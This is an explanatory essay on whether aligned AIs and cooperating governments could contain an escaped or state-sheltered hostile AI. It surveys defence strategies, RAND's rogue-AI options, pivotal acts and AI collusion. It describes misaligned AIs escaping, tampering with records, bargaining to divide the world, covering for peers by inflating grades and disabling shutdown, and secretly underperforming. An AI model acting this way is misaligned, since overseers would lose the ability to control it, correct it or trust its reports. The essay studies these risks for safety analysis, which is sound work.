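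Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people within hours by a factor of 3, and strengthening people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so an eighteenfold cut would bring that down to one or fewer and the outbreak would die out. But he gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined factor, and at the bottom of that range measles would still spread. An attacker might also design something more contagious than measles.

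Buterin doesn't expect people to come out of such a war unharmed. He argues that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. For defences on this scale to work, he says, three things must be true:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's defences at once.
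- It doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

He is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run, because developers with excellent tools could find every serious flaw before they release a program. He wants people to be protected against persuasion by AIs that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. At first, only politicians, civil servants and a few key programmers would need one.

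Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that an aligned rival could build such defences quickly, but doubts that one would exist in time. He thinks a six-month lag would probably be too long during an intelligence explosion. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replied under Kokotajlo's post that a six-month lag seems tolerable, because taking over and building physical defences would both take years.

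Part of the disagreement is about whether the attacker has to conquer anyone or only do irreversible harm. Better filters and safer software also don't determine who would win a long war, because a country whose power grid no AI can hack could still lose to a much larger robot army.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that people build defences before they need them. He asked why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. Buterin's technologies exist at least in early form, but most buildings still don't have them. An AI can design a good air filter quickly, but someone still has to pay for a billion of them.

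Buterin also wants to slow down superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced chips. He thinks the main danger comes from "military-adjacent actors", who will push for exemptions from it. If they succeeded, the careful developers would slow down while the agency carried on.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes when good AIs could at least keep up with a bad one. He supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, people with similar resources have a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence. They need aligned AI that is just as capable, or they could not work out what to copy. The influence also has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

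To see why this would help, suppose the world's resources are split into ten equal blocks, one held by the agency's AI and nine by people with aligned AIs. If the same rules apply to every block, and each of the nine follows the same strategy as the agency's AI, no block has an advantage. Each can expect to win a tenth of the total, so people keep about 90 per cent. They could do better by joining forces to shut down the agency's AI.

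Keeping 90 per cent falls far short of containing the bad AI. The AI still keeps a tenth, which may be enough to kill a great many people, and both shares are of whatever is left after the conflict.

Christiano discusses about ten ways the assumption could fail. One is that people need air, food and safety, while an AI with its own power stations and repair robots might not. It could threaten to poison farmland, and people could not make the same threat back. Shelters and food stores would narrow the difference, but people would have to use resources on them while the AI could use its own on fighting. This exception matters most for an escaped AI or a turned weapon. The rulers behind an obedient AI also need air and food, so their victims can threaten them in return.

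Another exception is that aligned AI may cost more to build or run. If people have 90 per cent of the world's chips but their AI gets only half as much done per chip as the agency's, their effective share falls to 82 per cent. If it gets a tenth as much done, their share falls to 47 per cent and the agency is stronger.

Delay can be worse. Suppose alignment puts the careful developers three months behind, roughly the minimum that Kokotajlo expects. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the delay lowers these developers' effective share from 90 per cent to 85. If AI has sped up that progress tenfold, the same delay lowers their share to 9 per cent. The agency would probably struggle to reach that speed with only a tenth of the chips, but the example shows that a large majority of the world's resources may not make up for a short delay.

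In the comments on Christiano's post, the AI researcher Wei Dai argued that an aligned AI that respects its owner's wishes may also have to respect the owner's mistakes, which an unaligned AI could exploit. If a minister refuses to approve a subtle plan because they don't understand it, their AI can't use it, even if an attacker's AI could. Christiano replied that people can give their AI broad instructions, such as to gain resources and keep them under the owner's control. This works better for making money than for war, where a government will probably want to approve particular attacks.

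Christiano himself worries that some people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, which would strengthen that AI. If the assumption can't be made to hold, Dai's alternatives are for one group to get far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or for governments to coordinate to prevent them.

### From detection to repair

Containing an AI that has escaped takes several steps, and AI does not help equally with all of them.

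Defenders first have to detect the bad AI. AI is well suited to this because it can read far more records of network traffic and chip use than people can. The next step is attribution, or working out whose AI it is and whether anyone is directing it. If defenders seize a server with a copy of the AI on it, they can compare the copy with known models, but a copy from a secret project may not match any of them.

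*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Players acted as senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The key need for an international response was to establish who was behind the attack, because other governments are unlikely to help with a shutdown if they suspect that the attack is really an American or Chinese operation.

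Someone then has to decide what to do, often without being sure that the threat is real. Suppose that one suspicious pattern in a hundred is a real escape, and that an AI monitor catches 99 per cent of real escapes but also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of harmless patterns. Only one alarm in six would then be real. Those odds may justify disconnecting a data centre for a day, but they would hardly justify bombing one in another country.

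Once defenders decide to act, they can cut off the hostile AI's computing power and money. Cloud companies can close its accounts, banks can freeze its funds, and utilities can cut power to a building where it runs. Friendly AIs help by quickly tracing payments and stolen passwords. Repair comes last and includes removing hidden copies of the hostile AI, fixing the flaws that let it in, and restoring damaged systems. Friendly AIs can do most of the software work, but replacing a burnt-out transformer also requires manufacturing and transport.

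The defenders' speed matters because an escaped AI may be copying itself. In this invented example, the number of copies doubles every week until defenders cut the AI off.

| Step | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | Weeks with AI and a plan agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribute | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cut off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Copies by then | 16,384 | 64 | 8 |

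AI saves eight weeks here. The slowest remaining step is the decision, which AI can inform but governments have to make. If they argue for three weeks, the number of copies grows eightfold.

Defenders don't have to find every copy at once. If each copy makes one more a week, the population shrinks as long as defenders remove the average copy in less than a week, just as an outbreak dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person. The AI could respond by keeping a few copies dormant. Defenders would then have to keep watching for years, but a dormant copy would fall further behind their newer AIs the longer it waited.

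### RAND's options for a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what a government could do if these steps failed and the AI had already spread around the world. It examines three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

The most drastic option is the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, which Delaney thought could set a rival's AI back by years. Vermeer is much less sure that it would. An ordinary building with metal siding and no windows cuts the pulse's strength tenfold, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike. People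 might also lose the power and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI.

The next option is to shut down the internet. A government could attack the system that routes traffic between networks, but it would need control of most of the large companies that carry the traffic, many of them abroad. Shutting down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses would be more practical, because organisations based in the United States run nine of its twelve groups of root servers. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting physical connections would be harder still, because there are more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned and over a thousand exchange points. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

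Vermeer's last option is to use other AIs against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have a large advantage because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. But the restrictions needed to keep it under human control might stop it from winning, and loosening them enough for it to win might make it a new danger.

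Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. He argues that the lack of good remedies makes it more important to prevent such a crisis, and that governments should plan and coordinate before one happens.

His findings are a reason not to rely on a last-minute rescue, but they don't show that containment must fail. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and assumes that America has no time to arrange help from others. In the invented example, that would be the situation if the world had let all fourteen weeks go by. He suggests that advance planning could let many countries act quickly together, which would probably do less damage than one country acting everywhere.

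### Law and borders

Trustworthy defenders also obey the law, while a bad AI can break into computers, steal money and blackmail people. A security company can defend its customers' machines but generally can't break into a stranger's machine to delete a copy of the AI. Police can get a warrant, though usually only for computers in their own country. An army or intelligence service can act abroad, but doing so risks starting a war.

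A recent case shows what the law allows and how slowly it can work. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. The department said China had paid the hackers behind this version of it. The FBI needed a series of court warrants, and French investigators had helped find the deletion method. Hackers had been using versions of PlugX for more than a decade, and the operation took no action against the hackers.

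Obeying the law brings advantages too. Lawful defenders can buy chips openly, ask the public for information and call on the police in dozens of countries. Legislatures could also let them act faster, for example by giving them standing permission to remove a dangerous AI from any infected machine. But this would let the government enter everyone's computers, and people might reasonably object to that before any disaster had happened.

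An AI might also gain a lot of power without breaking the law. With its AI's advice, the agency could buy companies, hire lobbyists and sign contracts. Police have no reason to act until someone breaks a law, and by then it may be too late to contain the AI.

### When a nuclear power shelters the AI

Containment is most plausible when an escaped AI threatens everyone, because the government that built it and rival states both have an interest in shutting it down. That government can give others the AI's code, its records and the names of the engineers who know it best. Containment is especially plausible if the AI is only slightly more capable than those hunting it and still depends on rented chips.

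Even then, the first government to know may keep quiet. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union didn't tell its neighbours, and the outside world found out two days later when radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. A military agency might try to recapture its AI secretly to avoid embarrassment or to hide the programme. Meanwhile the AI would be spreading, and other countries might have no comparable signal to alert them.

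An obedient AI sheltered by a nuclear power is much harder to contain. Foreign defenders may detect its attacks and even prove where they come from, but they can't close its accounts or switch off its data centres. If they delete its copies abroad, the original keeps running. The state supplies it with electricity, chips and money, guards its data centres with soldiers, and deters attacks on them with nuclear weapons.

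The defenders can still protect their own territory. They can remove the AI from their networks, stop selling the state chips, repair the damage and threaten retaliation. Buterin's preference for protecting possible victims over hunting attackers makes most sense here, since a country can install air filters at home without entering the hostile state. The rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller follows the same logic. Nuclear weapons help these defenders too, because the same threat that keeps them out of the agency's data centres may keep the agency's state from invading them.

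The result would be a standoff in which the bad AI survives but can't conquer everyone. The standoff can last only if the AI doesn't gain a decisive lead and has no single attack that does irreversible harm. If it is growing stronger quickly, the defenders have to decide whether to attack while they still can. An early attack has the best chance of working, but the evidence is then at its weakest and the state may have done nothing illegal. Waiting makes an attack easier to justify, but by then it may no longer be possible.

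A state would shelter its AI weapon for as long as the weapon followed orders, and might ask foreign governments for help once it stopped. By then those governments could be at war with that state, and would have to decide quickly whether the request was a trick.

The United Nations would not be much help if a state sheltered a bad AI. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action. All five also have nuclear weapons, so they are among the states best able to shelter such an AI.

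### One friendly AI that stops all the others

If containment looks too uncertain, the remaining hope may be to prevent other dangerous AIs from existing. In discussions of AI risk, a "pivotal act" is a single drastic step the first friendly AI takes to ensure this. The usual example is destroying every advanced AI chip that the AI's owners don't control. More modest versions would sabotage rival projects through their software and then monitor everyone closely enough to stop new projects.

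Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reluctantly concludes that powerful good AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The options he considers more realistic are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, building an enormous defence system, or relying on friendly AIs that people could no longer correct or switch off.

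The case for a pivotal act gets stronger as dangerous AI becomes easier to build. Friendly AIs acting as a police force would have to stop every bad AI that appears. If they have a 2 per cent chance of failing each time, their chance of stopping fifty in a row is about 36 per cent. A pivotal act, in which one AI prevents all fifty from being built, would replace these many small risks with one large one.

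But that one risk includes most of what people fear from the agency. The friendly AI would have to overpower every rival project, including those that nuclear powers protect, and then stay strong enough to stop new ones. Foreign governments could not tell its attack from an attempt at conquest, because in practice it would be one, and they might respond with nuclear weapons.

Buterin fears that building up one dominant AI would make people less safe, because they would have no countermeasures left if it turned out to be misaligned. He expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the armed forces, which would make it harder to align. Good alignment would not be enough either, because an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would leave them in charge of everyone else, and their successors might be worse people.

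If one AI can easily stop all the others, the careful developers could do it first, but so could the agency. If it's hard to stop the others, a pivotal act will probably fail, but the agency's AI will also struggle to take over. Stopping rivals is harder for a friendly AI, though, because it has to keep people alive and free, whereas a misaligned one may not care what it destroys. So there could be a period in which a bad AI can do irreversible harm and no good AI can safely prevent it.

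Some people want prevention without a single enforcer. Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about one dominant AI and would prefer governments to regulate AGI together, through a body no more dominant than the Security Council. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes that states and an international body both monitor advanced chips and keep AI below agreed limits. The body could cut off access to the chips and models it controls. States could escalate from using off-switches that they hold collectively to, in extreme cases, one state acting alone. The world would then not have to trust any single government or AI with its safety. But the off-switches would work only in data centres that had them, and a determined agency would keep its best chips elsewhere.

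## Whether the defending AIs would be loyal and act together

The defending AIs can restrain an unfriendly one only if they really are friendly. Each of the nine careful developers may believe its AI would defend people, and some or all of them may be wrong. An AI that is perfectly loyal to its owner may also stay out of the fight if the owner wants it to.

### One aligned AI in ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful allies. They tentatively conclude that many AIs are safer than one.

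If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of *n* is aligned is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent for ten AIs and 99.5 per cent for fifty. But one aligned AI among fifty may not be able to protect anyone. The argument requires what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and it depends heavily on how large that is. The table shows the chance of reaching it under the same 10 per cent assumption.

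| Share of AIs that must be aligned | One AI | Ten AIs | A hundred AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost 0% |
| More than half | 10% | About 0.01% | Almost 0% |

As the population grows, the aligned share settles near a tenth. Extra AIs therefore help if the critical mass is below a tenth and do harm if it is above. If the other nine-tenths joined forces, the aligned tenth could hold out only if defence were at least nine times as easy as attack. It would need a much smaller defensive advantage if the others were fighting one another, although people might then die in a war that was not aimed at them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that danger, and also hope that people could gain influence by joining a larger coalition, as small states do in alliances.

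The case for containment assumes that each AI has a better than one in ten chance of being aligned, because the nine developers are careful. If each AI had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, ten independent AIs would include an aligned majority 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single AI. If each AI were more likely to be misaligned than aligned, an aligned majority among ten would be less likely than a single AI being aligned.

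### Ten AIs built the same way

Suppose instead that all ten developers use the same training method, which has a 90 per cent chance of working. Then either all ten AIs are aligned or none are. The chance of having no aligned majority rises from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 10, so ten AIs offer no more protection than one.

Real developers fall somewhere between these extremes. They copy one another's methods, train on much of the same text and use similar tests, so an AI that can hide its goals from one company's testers might also fool another's. As AI takes over more of the research, one model may also help build several others.

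Common methods do let everyone benefit when somebody finds a flaw. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that a world with many AIs gives people more than one attempt at alignment, because if the first AI turns out badly, they can learn from it before they build the second and third. He thinks the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had needed to align GPT-4 without ever seeing a system like it. Having more attempts helps, provided that people notice the early failures and survive them.

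Millidge also gives reasons why AIs that start out loyal might not stay loyal. An AI that devotes part of its effort to helping people may fall behind one that puts everything into its own growth. AIs that keep learning will keep revising their views, and even random changes would mostly move those views further from human values.

Some AIs could be disloyal because someone deliberately made them so. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that the leaders of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to them, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A spy working for the reckless agency might try the same thing inside one of the careful companies. Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties.

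### Whether AIs would conspire

AIs with different goals might still collude, meaning they secretly cooperate against the people relying on them. If the guards could make a private deal with the agency's AI, adding more guards might only give it more allies.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can make such deals very hard to strike. He is mainly concerned with AIs that answer questions and check one another's answers. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that talk freely, remember their past dealings and can succeed even if some of them refuse to take part. Developers can instead use many AIs with different training and opposing tasks, let them exchange only what the work requires, and start each task with no memory of the last. A single honest critic could then expose a false answer.

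If each of twenty critics has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting a deception, the chance that they all stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. If the critics are copies of one model and all make the same choice, that chance is 80 per cent. Drexler's plan therefore needs many critics that differ from one another. He claims only that some arrangements would resist collusion, which is enough to answer people who say collusion is inevitable.

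Yudkowsky expects such arrangements to fail against superintelligences. If twenty AIs would all do better by cooperating, they have a strong reason to find a way, and they may think of one that their designers missed. Even two AIs with completely different goals might prefer taking half the world each to staying under human control. He thinks the AIs could predict one another's choices well enough to rely on a deal, and that people would have no part in it because they couldn't predict the AIs' choices.

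Trust between two AIs may be hard to establish, because each would have reason to betray the other as soon as it could win alone. An AI also normally can't inspect a rival company's AI the way that company can. If AIs found a reliable way to verify one another's intentions, their owners could probably use it too.

Drexler's conditions are easiest to impose inside a single company's data centre, but AIs defending against a hostile AI across the open internet may need the opposite conditions.

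| | Makes collusion harder | Helps guards respond quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Contact between AIs | A few narrow channels | Rapid sharing of warnings |
| Memory | Every task starts afresh | Records of earlier attacks |
| Knowledge | Only what the task requires | A picture of the whole attack |

Developers could partly deal with this by dividing the work. One group of AIs would fight the attack and communicate freely, while a second group, kept under Drexler's conditions, would check the first group's actions. The checkers would be slower, so they might discover a betrayal only after it had succeeded.

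What a misaligned guard could gain by changing sides depends partly on how it expects its owners to treat it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, and people shut the AI down with probability *p* at each step. Staying under human control is worth

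1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

Seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*, where γ is how much the AI values the future and *C* is what it loses by rebelling. If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown, *p*, is 1 per cent, staying loyal is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI rebels if *C* is below about 49. If *p* is only 0.1 per cent, it rebels only if *C* is below 8. An AI that cares much less about the future, with γ at 0.9, stays loyal even if *C* is zero.

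The model assumes that a rebellion always succeeds, so it overstates how attractive rebellion would be. It still suggests that an attacker could recruit a misaligned guard by offering help that lowers the cost of rebelling. An aligned guard would refuse, because it counts harm to people as an enormous cost. Saklakov leaves open whether two misaligned AIs would cooperate against people or compete with each other.

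Collusion might also develop slowly and in public. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how AIs about as capable as people could learn to act together. They might begin with strikes at companies that employ AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits AIs and vote on joint decisions. Later they might pay for their own police and collect taxes. Governments would see most of this and could stop it or negotiate, so this kind of collusion threatens containment less than a secret deal during an attack.

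### When AIs bargain with each other

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the deal that Yudkowsky expects. In one branch of the scenario, as Millidge summarises it, the leading American AI forms a coalition with its weaker Chinese rival and they split the world between them, so neither AI protects people from the other.

A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), adds a loyal AI. Three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development. One has built a misaligned AI, Agent-4, and another has built an aligned one, Elara-3. When Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese AI, also misaligned, joins forces with the copy instead of reporting it. To prevent betrayal, the two combine their operations so closely that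 neither can seize power alone.

The American government then has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment, using copies isolated from the rest to prevent collusion. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be certain. The president orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then it has escaped, and more than a dozen countries begin using it.

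The two misaligned AIs eventually put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts it, while the other two hide it from the governments they are supposed to serve.

In this scenario, one loyal AI out of three, Elara-3, is enough to save people, largely because the United States gives it so much computing power. But Elara-3 doesn't contain the other two. They demand more than their strength justifies because they know it wants to avoid a war that would kill people. An AI's concern for people can therefore weaken its bargaining position, just as concern for hostages can weaken a government's.

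The AI Futures Project's commentary lists advantages for both aligned and misaligned AIs. An aligned AI can truthfully argue that it is aligned, and people who believe it will give it resources. A misaligned AI is free to break the law and to choose where it attacks. The scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and its main author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo thinks the events happen a bit too fast and end a bit too well, though he says similar things occur quite often in the project's war games. The scenario shows how a mixed group of AIs might behave, but we can't tell from it how likely that is.

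Millidge is more confident that rival AIs would stop the strongest one. In multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, the strongest player's lead tends to grow, and the others form alliances to stop it. He expects AIs to do the same if several emerge at about the same time, and he expects their coalition to defeat a leader that might beat any one of them alone.

The defence works only while the coalition holds together. Suppose the agency's AI is as strong as four of the careful developers' AIs, and attack and defence are evenly matched. If all nine developers' AIs fight, they win easily. If three stay out, the remaining six still have the advantage. But if those three join the agency's AI, the six face the equivalent of seven and lose. An AI that changes sides therefore helps the attacker twice as much as one that stays out.

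Millidge accepts that real history fits the games less well. Players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning, while empires communicated slowly and had other goals too. He also points out that AIs might escape the stalemate by agreeing to divide the universe according to their strength.

Even if the coalition defeats the agency's AI, people could still lose control to the AIs that beat it. The coalition's members might oppose the agency's AI only because they don't want it to rule them, and misaligned AIs would have that motive just as aligned ones would.

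### What present models do

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeats an experiment on whether AI models protect one another from shutdown. It tests five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, running each one 50 times in each situation. In some runs, the model had to grade another AI's poor work, and a low grade meant the other AI would be shut down. In others, it had to clear files from a server that held the other AI. The model also saw a record of how well the two had worked together, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

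Some models inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the other AI to a different server. They favoured the other AI even when the two had worked together badly, and more so when they had worked together well. A further test of four models replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI.

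This is some evidence against the idea that AIs are especially loyal to other AIs. It is less reassuring about using them as guards, since a guard that covers for its colleagues is unreliable whether they are AIs or humans. Owners could reduce the problem by hiding from auditors who did the work and by replacing auditors often, which also fits Drexler's advice to limit what each AI knows.

It is hard to predict from the experiment how stronger models would behave. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their colleagues less. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, tested at three stages of training, the combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed, going from 16.3 per cent to 15.1. Copying the other AI fell from 9.1 per cent to 2.8, so an owner who checked only for copying would have thought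 that training had largely solved the problem, but behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 per cent to 5.0.

AI agents have also cooperated without permission outside such experiments. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* cites an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up a message board and taken actions to help one another, all without authorisation. Drexler's safeguards depend on controlling the communication channels between AIs, and the incident shows that agents can create channels their owners didn't plan. These agents all belonged to one company, however, so the incident doesn't show that rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

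A defending AI could also fail people by secretly doing less than it could. If thousands of defending AIs were copies of one model with a hidden tendency to hold back on certain tasks, they would all underperform on those tasks at once. If each did only two-thirds as much as its owners expected, a commander would overestimate the strength of the defence by 50%.

Neither the shutdown experiment nor the Hugging Face incident shows what a guard would do if a much more capable AI offered it a deal. Today's models are far weaker than the AIs Yudkowsky has in mind, and the experiment tested only small favours. The experiment and the incident are reasons not to take AIs' loyalty for granted, but they provide little support for the stronger claim that AIs of every kind would unite against people.

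### Whether rival owners would pool their defences

Loyal defending AIs can still fail if their owners won't let them work together. A government that helps a rival repair its software has to reveal flaws that it might have used for spying. Lending the rival a defensive AI lets the rival see how capable that AI is. If the agency's AI attacks only one country at first, that country's enemies may be glad to see the country weakened.

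In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany but failed to agree on an alliance. Stalin made a pact with Hitler that August, and the two secretly divided eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. A hostile state with a powerful AI could offer its rivals similar bargains one at a time.

Developers might also leave the work to others. Suppose a defence succeeds if at least six of the nine careful developers join. One developer's choice then matters only if exactly five of the other eight join. If each of the others joins with an independent probability of 70 per cent, that happens about a quarter of the time. At 95 per cent, it happens about once in 185 cases, so a developer that trusts the others to join may see little reason to do so itself. This temptation should be weaker for a developer that recognises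 that failure would be irreversible, because even a 1 in 185 chance of preventing human extinction is worth a lot.

An alliance of like-minded countries would solve part of the problem, but it would make a joint defence with China harder to arrange. If six of the nine careful developers belonged to the alliance and three were Chinese, an agency as strong as seven developers could beat the alliance but not all nine. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark says that such a strategy is gaining support in American and allied circles, where some supporters call it the "entente" and others privately call it "crush China". He argues that it is fundamentally flawed and would harm American security.

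Rivals may not cooperate even when one offers the others help. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States regards Agent-4 as a threat to everyone and sets aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that let inspectors search their data centres for it. Russia, India, Brazil and others are more afraid of the United States than of Agent-4. They refuse because accepting would leave them dependent on America, while Agent-4 offers them power of their own.

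Rival states have sometimes shared a defence when neither could use it as a weapon. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union donated huge quantities of smallpox vaccine to a World Health Organization campaign led by an American, and by 1980 the disease was gone. Governments could likewise begin by sharing vaccine designs, air filters and warnings about escaped AI systems. Sharing the AIs that hunt for copies of a hostile AI would be much harder, because they could also break into a rival's computers.

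If a government decides to stand aside, its intent-aligned AI will too. A pro-human AI might try to protect people in other countries anyway, but few governments would want an AI that could join a war against their wishes.
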